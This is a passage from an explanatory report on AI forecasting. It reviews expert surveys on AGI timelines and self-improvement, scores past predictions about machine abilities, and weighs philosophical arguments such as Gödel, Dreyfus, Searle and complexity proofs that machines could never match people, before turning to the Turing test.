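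The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that a quarter of the field changed its mind in a year and a half. The AAAI question was about scaling up, which means using the same methods with more data and computing power. A researcher may well think that scaling up won't be enough but that a series of modest improvements to training would be. That researcher would agree with the 76% in the AAAI survey without saying in the Cybernews survey that a fundamental breakthrough is needed. How many people doubt current methods is also a separate question from the technical reasons for doubting them.

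The Cybernews sample is weak evidence. Anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI could qualify, even if the paper was an unreviewed preprint. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the 52.4% could easily be a minority of the field. People who answer an online poll about AI from a news site may also have stronger opinions than their colleagues. The poll can't show whether most researchers want a breakthrough, but it can support the claim that few think AGI is impossible, because the true share would still be small even if it were several times higher than the poll found.

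### What they expect of self-improvement

In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress speeds up more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct.

The same respondents were more cautious about how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. Their median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. So the typical respondent took the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously but thought machines would probably need more than two years, and perhaps decades, to go from matching people to far surpassing them.

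In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance of a smaller acceleration, in which AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems had become better than human researchers at month-long projects. It may have stayed that low because they expected the slow parts of research, such as waiting for a training run to show whether an idea works, to limit the overall pace.

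*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the same range, 8% to 20%, for the chance that the growth rate of effective compute will triple by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as though they were extra computing power. The forecasts date from August 2025. The paper also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who in May 2026 estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

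Clark's figure is far higher, but he was predicting that an AI would be able to build its successor unaided, not that progress would speed up. He could be right without progress getting any faster, because the AI might take as long as a human team would. And a company could triple its pace with AI tools while people still directed the work. Clark also made his forecast nine months later and works at a company that builds these systems, which gives him a closer view of them but also a reason to believe in their promise.

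For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and others at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed on the stages by which AI would take over AI research, but disagreed about what would happen once it could do that work on its own. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

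Company researchers may expect more because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. Or people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies, where their colleagues reinforce the belief. Interviews with 25 people can't distinguish between these explanations or show how common either view is in the field. One of the worries the interviewees raised most often was that AI would speed up progress out of public view. If that happened, academics would be among the last to see the evidence that could change their minds.

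Some researchers think self-improvement has already begun. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement exists today, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years, while 2.9%, or three people, said it would never happen. Playtech defines the term as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then carry on with little human involvement. Respondents could say this exists because AI already writes much of the code at AI companies, or say it doesn't because they think the work there still depends too much on people.

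## How well have past predictions about machine abilities held up?

People have been predicting what machines will and won't do since the 1950s, so we can compare today's forecasts with a long record of earlier ones. Many people rely on a rule of thumb instead. Some believe that sceptics about AI always turn out to be wrong, which leaves them no reason to listen to people who expect a lasting human lead. Others believe that human-level AI is always twenty years away, and so have no reason to listen to the researchers who now predict it for 2042.

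### Sceptics who were wrong

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation takes intuition, which computers can't have. Muehlhauser (2016) read many early predictions in full for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, and found that Taube gave hardly any reason why a computer couldn't have something like intuition. Computers now translate well enough for everyday use, whether or not we call their ability intuition.

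In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do almost nothing except play chess. That year Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a *New York Times* reporter that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. According to *Computer Go*, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol nineteen years later, in 2016, and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

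More recent doubts about AI's abilities were proved wrong sooner. In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would give good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer, and their median date was 2032. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judges ruled that ChatGPT met this milestone three months after the survey ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025. AI systems reached that level that month.

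Of these people, only Taube thought machines could never do the task. Hofstadter was guessing what else a chess champion would need, and the others expected success to take longer than it did.

### Sceptics who were right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a famous attack on AI in 1965. Muehlhauser expected to find it weak, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Later machines refuted some of his statements as literally worded, but what he meant held up well.

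Other sceptics made more modest claims. In 1966 an American advisory committee correctly saw no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text. In 1984 companies were investing heavily in "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Senior researchers warned that year that inflated hopes could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, and one did follow.

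Sceptics have often been right that a method wouldn't be enough, or that success wasn't close. Their record is much worse when they said that no machine could do a particular task.

### Optimists who were wrong

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the second forecast, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service.

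The context of comparative advantage makes Simon's forecast only slightly more defensible. Comparative advantage is about who should do a job rather than who can. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him because her time is worth more in court. Simon's forecast was therefore weaker than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which also sets a limit on cost, but he was still wrong to expect that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980.

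Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off explosive progress in science by 1978, and in 1970 he moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any person to 1994, give or take ten years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that we should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still training them five years later.

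The most extreme quotation from the early period may be false. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

### What the famous cases leave out

Selective examples can make either side look foolish. A list of failed "never" claims includes only tasks that machines have since learned to do, because the other claims can't yet be refuted. A list of failed "soon" claims over-represents people who made bold predictions in public. Muehlhauser points out that most early AI publications gave no timetable, and that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

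A survey from 1972 gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Most were too optimistic, since no machine had met any strict definition of adult human intelligence by the end of 2022. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide, describes a rough comparison in which surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people.

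We would need to score all the old predictions to know which side did better, and that is rarely possible. Muehlhauser (2019) tried to do this for long-range forecasts in general in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that many were too vague to judge. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, reportedly said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", a range so wide that it would be hard to prove him wrong.

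### Is it always twenty years away?

The best-known evidence that people tend to predict human-level AI about 20 years ahead comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated predictions and found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. They called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates and concluded that experts were no different from non-experts.

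Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, so several people, including I. J. Good, counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 27% of AI researchers had named a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% of people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 47% of futurists. The rule that predictions fall in this range therefore described people who were already enthusiastic about AGI better than it described the field.

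The claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away had some truth in it. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), the median published forecast had moved later by about a year per calendar year. But in AI Impacts' surveys since then, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has fallen from 45 years to 18. The latest figure is close to twenty years, but the wait has not stayed constant.

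### Forecasts that somebody scored

Forecasts with a precise question and a deadline give much better evidence than famous remarks. In 2023 Alexander graded the predictions that AI researchers had made in 2016 for 32 milestones. Six of their dates were too early and six too late, and AI became able to write high-school history essays in 2023, the year the median researcher had expected. He also graded the 2022 survey, which used the same questions, and found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none later.

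The second result makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could be early but not yet late. Still, the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, and good forecasts would have produced only about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Researchers also gave future dates for feats that AI had already achieved. They expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although the judges thought a program had reached that standard in 2019.

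The 169 specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the actual results on four measures, the Olympiad and tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while specialists gave 24.6%. One unexpectedly good generation of language models could have raised all four scores, so these failures are not independent. But the participants weren't cautious about every technology, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

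Later forecasts by the LEAP panel were also too low. In late 2025 its median expert expected that in 2026 the best model would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, and that this would rise to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect expected two correct solutions for 2026, and GPT-5.2 produced five. Earlier models had together already solved three.

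In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon on software tasks that a model would reach by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, already passing the public's year-end forecast and nearly reaching the experts'.

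People who follow AI closely did better in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts by 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They were asked about the best scores at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
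| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They did worse on revenue, expecting a combined annualised $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was too low, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion.

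Most forecasts for 2026 don't have final results yet. In Planned Obsolescence's early review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster thought the prediction was wrong, but on closer inspection decided the case was ambiguous. Even an ambiguous case in 2026 is decades earlier than researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, since they forecast a similar milestone, proving theorems fit for such journals, for 2066.

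People may also be generous when they grade their own predictions. State of AI Report (2026) marks itself correct for forecasting that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. It does so because the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first in web development, although the model did not lead overall.

### Fast benchmarks, distant AGI

Underestimating AI's test scores doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI too late. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will need six years to master a set of programming tests and another thirty to learn skills the tests leave out, such as working for months towards a vague goal. If AI masters the tests in two years, her date for all-round ability becomes only four years earlier. She should shorten the other thirty years too if she thought those skills were hard for the same reasons.

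Epoch AI similarly distinguishes two reasons someone may expect AGI late. They may expect slow progress on benchmarks, or they may think high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model can do the rest of the work. The problems in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model can therefore beat the human baseline on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a research project.

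Accurate benchmark forecasts don't establish when AGI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the accuracy of the 2025 forecasts would "naively" suggest that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is on track for 2030, the forecasters' median date. But in the same survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner.

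People who expect AGI late have more trouble dismissing the revenue figures than test scores, because customers pay for useful work. But revenue doesn't measure all-round ability, since companies may pay a great deal for a system that is good at programming and little else.

### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

Many people in AI complain that whenever a machine learns a skill, sceptics decide the skill never needed real intelligence. Smith (2026), summarising the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries among the fields that people had believed were beyond AI's reach but that it is now transforming.

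The usual reply is that the tests were poor proxies because they measured something that goes with general intelligence in people but not in machines. Chess supports this reply. Some of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Hofstadter also linked chess mastery to general intelligence, though he drew a sceptical conclusion from the link. Deep Blue showed that a machine could master chess without general intelligence. It would have been absurd to call it generally intelligent just because people had once expected only a general intelligence to play that well.

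The reply is less convincing for language models, because one system now does well on many different tests, and they are unlikely to all be poor proxies in the same way. It still has some force, since developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Sceptics can avoid the charge of moving the goalposts by saying in advance what a machine would have to do to change their minds. Optimists should do the same, because otherwise they can declare victory whenever a machine passes an impressive test.

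## Is there a reason in principle why machines could never match people?

Several philosophers, logicians and cognitive scientists think they have a sound argument that no machine could ever have a certain human ability. If any of them is right, machines will never match people at every skill. Past forecasts can't settle the question, because machines may lack a skill today and learn it next year.

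Most people who say that a machine will never do something give no argument. Turing (1950), the paper that introduced his test, lists some examples: a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. Turing thought people believed such things because every machine they had seen was ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose. An English child who has met only English speakers may similarly conclude that everybody speaks English.

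It also matters whether an argument is about what a machine can do or about what goes on inside it. A proof that machines can't be conscious would not show that they can't do an accountant's job.

### The brain is a physical system

The main reason to think that machines could match people is that the brain is a physical system, and it does everything people do with their minds, such as composing music, diagnosing illnesses and learning languages. Unless the brain has some feature that nobody could reproduce, another physical system could do these things too.

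Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject the idea that machines could match people. Turing answered that objection in religious terms. He wrote that if God is all-powerful, God could give a soul to an elephant, and could presumably do the same for a machine.

The argument so far is about physical systems in general, and applying it to computers takes a further step. Turing explained that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any machine that moves in definite steps between distinct states. The brain may not be such a machine. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a broader principle, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rightly stress that this is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem. But a simulation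 may not have to be perfect. Brain cells die and misfire all the time without much effect on a person's ability to do algebra, so a rough copy of a brain might be able to do algebra too.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into two arguments. One is about emulation, which means running a copy of the brain's workings on a computer:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
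3. If they do, the result will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI, unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build it.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead and copy what works, should be able to produce it too. Evolution's success is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard that would be, because we could only ask the question on a planet where evolution had succeeded, and for all we know it failed on a billion others. But it still shows that a process that doesn't understand intelligence can produce it, which matters for some of the objections.

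### Machines that originate nothing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Extended to all computers, the argument is that a computer only carries out orders, and originating something means going beyond one's orders, so no computer can originate anything. This is a claim about performance, since a machine with that limit could never find a new theorem.

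Turing replied that Lovelace had seen no evidence of originality in the machines of her time, which doesn't show that no machine could have it. He also wondered whether people would pass the same test, since someone who does original work can't be certain that it didn't grow out of something they were taught. Machines often surprised him, because he hadn't fully worked out what his instructions would lead to.

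His last point is the most useful because Lovelace confuses ordering a procedure with knowing its result. The people who built AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol, so they can't have told it which moves to play. A critic may still give them all the credit for a good move, without showing that a machine can't find one.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves at least one true statement of arithmetic unproved. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

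For any such system S, he showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S proved it, the statement would be false, and S would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, it can't prove the statement, which is therefore true. Logicians call this statement the Gödel sentence of S.

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this that minds are not machines:

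1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows definite rules, so what it can produce matches what some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so the machine can't produce that sentence as true.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine can't, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

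Lucas points out that giving the machine the missing sentence as a new axiom makes a different machine, which has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same happens if engineers build in a procedure that keeps adding such sentences for ever. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must commit to one machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence that it can't prove.

Most critics attack the premise that a person can see that the sentence is true. Gödel showed only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that much as well. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. The machine can't prove this, because Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If our minds were such systems, we couldn't prove our own consistency either, and we wouldn't know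 that our own Gödel sentences were true. Lucas therefore has to show that we know we are consistent. He can't assume it, because that would mean assuming that we differ from machines.

Lucas anticipated this objection. People do contradict themselves, he wrote, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them. An inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. He also thought we have to assume our own consistency in order to think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that we could need to assume it and still be wrong. A contradiction could also go unnoticed for a long time. Lucas himself mentions that the everyday idea of a set turned out to be inconsistent. We can't just take mathematicians' word that they are consistent either, because they aren't reliable enough. In 1879 Alfred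 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error for eleven years.

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to improve the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. F is still sound if I add the assumption that I am F, which gives a larger system, F′. I can now see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ can't prove that sentence, but if I am F, then F′ can prove everything I can, which is a contradiction. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures my reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that I know I am sound, which is much the same difficulty Lucas had. Penrose answered that he meant only the truths that mathematicians find "unassailable",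 but the computer scientist Drew McDermott found that term too vague to help.

Even a perfectly consistent person might be unable to find their own Gödel sentence. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that the formal system behind a human mind could be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to write that sentence down. People also have blind spots like the one Lucas found in machines. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that their minds are of a higher kind than his.

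Lucas's argument is about performance, but even if it worked, machines would fall short of people by very little. Lucas accepts that a machine could simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour and denies only that one machine could simulate them all. He calls the question that machines fail to answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He also allows that people might some day build something so complex that it answered Gödel's question correctly, but he says it would then be a mind and no longer count as a machine. A computer system that matched people at everything would therefore not refute him.

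### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, whose attack on the AI of the 1960s held up well, thought that human skill doesn't come from following rules. A learner changes gear at a set speed because the instructor said so, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. Experts often can't state any rules that would reproduce what they do. When they offer one, it has exceptions that depend on the situation, and a second rule for spotting the exceptions would have exceptions too. His argument was roughly this:

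1. A computer can have a skill only if somebody writes the skill down as explicit rules.
2. Nobody can write down most everyday human skills, because they depend on an open-ended sense of what matters in a situation.
3. So computers will never have those skills.

This argument is about performance, and it explains well why hand-written programs did so badly at ordinary tasks such as understanding a children's story. But systems that learn don't need anyone to write the skill down as rules. No one can state rules that reliably distinguish a cat from a dog in a photograph, yet neural networks learn to do it from examples. A trained network does follow rules in a sense, but they are rules for adding and multiplying numbers rather than descriptions of what a cat looks like.

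People also acquire many of their abilities through long training, which is why *The New Associationism* (2026) treats AI as a possible model of human learning. The paper also lists important differences. AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, and they fail in ways that people don't.

Learning systems therefore escape the objection about rules. In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that neural networks could do without explicit rules, but they doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared our bodies and needs. Landgrebe and Smith make a related claim about practical intelligence. They say it works below the level of consciousness, and they think nobody could ever supply the training data for it. That is more plausible for plumbing than for tax law, since plumbers leave few written records of how a stuck joint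 feels. But a robot with sensors in its hands could collect data by attempting the work, so it is hard to defend the claim that nobody could ever supply it.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published his best-known thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for the shapes he sees and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers in Chinese. The people outside believe he speaks Chinese, although he doesn't understand a word.

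Searle thought a computer is in the same position as the man. Programs handle symbols only by their form, understanding requires knowing what the symbols mean, and form alone doesn't supply meaning. So running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man, book and room together do understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still understand nothing. Philosophers haven't settled the matter.

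We can judge what the argument implies for skill without knowing who is right. In Searle's story, the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If they weren't, the story would show only that a bad program doesn't understand Chinese. The argument therefore allows a machine to equal people at answering questions, and the room could translate a letter just as well as a person could.

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made an earlier version of the same objection, saying that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard we could be sure only of our own minds, since we judge other people's by what they say and do.

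A lack of understanding could still matter if it made a machine fail at unfamiliar problems. That is a prediction about performance, which tests can check. Searle's Chinese room can't support that prediction, because he assumes the room answers as well as a native Chinese speaker.

### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation, so some program must exist that behaves as people do. But they offer a proof that nobody can feasibly find it by machine learning, because the task is *intractable*, meaning that the work grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no computer could finish it for realistic ones.

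They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Ingenia has flawless examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The resulting program only has to fit in the available memory and choose human-like behaviour a little more often than chance. If people might respond to a situation in two of ten possible ways, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so the program has to do better than that. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d, where n is the length of a situation's description and d is a fixed number. The learning method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

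The proof shows that if Ingenia could do this quickly, a problem that is known to be hard would become easy:

1. In a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives samples, each a string of 0s and 1s with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to find out which.
2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable.
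3. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's samples several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would exist. If not, none would.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such learning method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it properly. They expect such systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they seem.

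*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found a gap in the third step. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour without solving the puzzle, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof does rule out a method that learns from every such source, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions can't feasibly be learned from examples.

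To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Neural networks had learned to label the photographs by 2012.

Real data is easier because it has structure. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and human sentences mostly obey grammar. A learning method can exploit this structure if it has suitable built-in tendencies, which researchers call *inductive biases*. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. The right biases for human behaviour as a whole may not exist, or nobody may ever find them, but the proof doesn't address this.

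To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They might start from the fact that people can carry out procedures such as encryption with pen and paper, and nobody could learn to predict the results from examples alone. But Guerzhoy notes that the examples might include the intermediate steps, or the code for the procedure, which would make the task much easier. He claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn human behaviour, not that he has proved they can.

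Even a repaired proof would be about behaving like people, which is different from doing as well as they do. Chess programs don't choose moves the way people do, but they beat the best human players.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is entirely physical and still conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. Their argument is about performance:

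1. Computers run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. So no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if it evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. They accept that partial models of such systems exist. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather but not all of it. They also say there that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model those mathematically.

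Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an earlier version of the argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They held that AGI would have to emulate how people behave in dialogue, and that no mathematical model can capture that behavior. Millions of people have since held long conversations with language models, which makes the claim harder to believe.

The newer version depends on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that is not ergodic, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Across all players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once ends up with $90, a loss of about 5% a round. In the long run nearly everyone loses almost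 everything, while a few players win enough to keep the average rising.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a similar problem because it also relies on averages. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples. Under the usual theory, the model will then do well on new examples from the same source. If the source keeps changing, low error in training doesn't guarantee low error on new examples, and Landgrebe and Smith think human life always changes in this way.

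Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but people don't have one either. A person's brain has also learned only from the past, its own and that of its ancestors. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, which they call intelligence. If so, a purely physical system can cope with a changing world after experiencing only the past. They would have to show that no computer could do the same. Their reason is that we can't obtain a model of the brain, but a machine might cope without being such a model, since evolution had no model of anything when it produced brains that cope.

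Supporters of AI sometimes overreach in reply by citing a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorem shows that networks have enough capacity, but not that they can learn what people do. Landgrebe and Smith point out that it doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it applies only when there is a fixed function to approximate.

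Landgrebe and Smith also reply to the argument from emulation. They say that simulating a brain exactly would require the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles and a description of everything around the brain. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle, but an emulation might only need to copy the cells and connections that affect behaviour. They add that even an exact simulation would produce just one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. But a simulated surgeon wouldn't need to predict the world any better than a real surgeon does.

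Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines can't cope with sequences that are absent from their training. They make the testable prediction that machines would fail if developers kept renewing their tests with material the models had never seen. GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 count against this, although those environments are far simpler than a working life. Much of their paper criticises benchmarks, partly because models may have seen the answers in training, but they accept that a faulty benchmark is no evidence that AGI is impossible.

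### Cost, time and method

Something can be possible in principle and still never happen. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". The brain proves that human-level intelligence can exist, but we can infer little from it about how hard it would be to build another system with such intelligence.

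How much computing power an emulation needs depends on how detailed it has to be. Copying each brain cell's overall activity would take far less than copying the molecules inside it, and nobody yet knows which would be enough. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, so intelligence doesn't have to use much energy, though it may still use a great deal on the chips people know how to make.

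We can't infer a date from these arguments either. Chalmers expected human-level AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Evolution took billions of years to produce human intelligence. Engineers should be much faster, but we can't tell from evolution how much faster.

The brain's existence doesn't show that language models are the right method. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so there must be a much more efficient way to learn language than the one AI companies use.

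## Can people still tell an AI from a human in conversation, and what does that show?

The oldest test of artificial intelligence is a conversation, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He started from a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man pretending to be her, and tries to identify the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. If judges were wrong as often as they had been with the man, the machine would have done as well as a person at pretending to be the woman.

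Researchers today usually leave out the man and the woman from Turing's original game. In the three-party version of the test, a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time, both claim to be human, and the judge picks one. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time, so a machine that wins 50% of its games is as convincing as the people it plays against. In the two-party version, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. This is easier to organise, but a judge who assumes everyone is human would pass every machine, so the results mean little unless we also know how often judges decide that real people are human.

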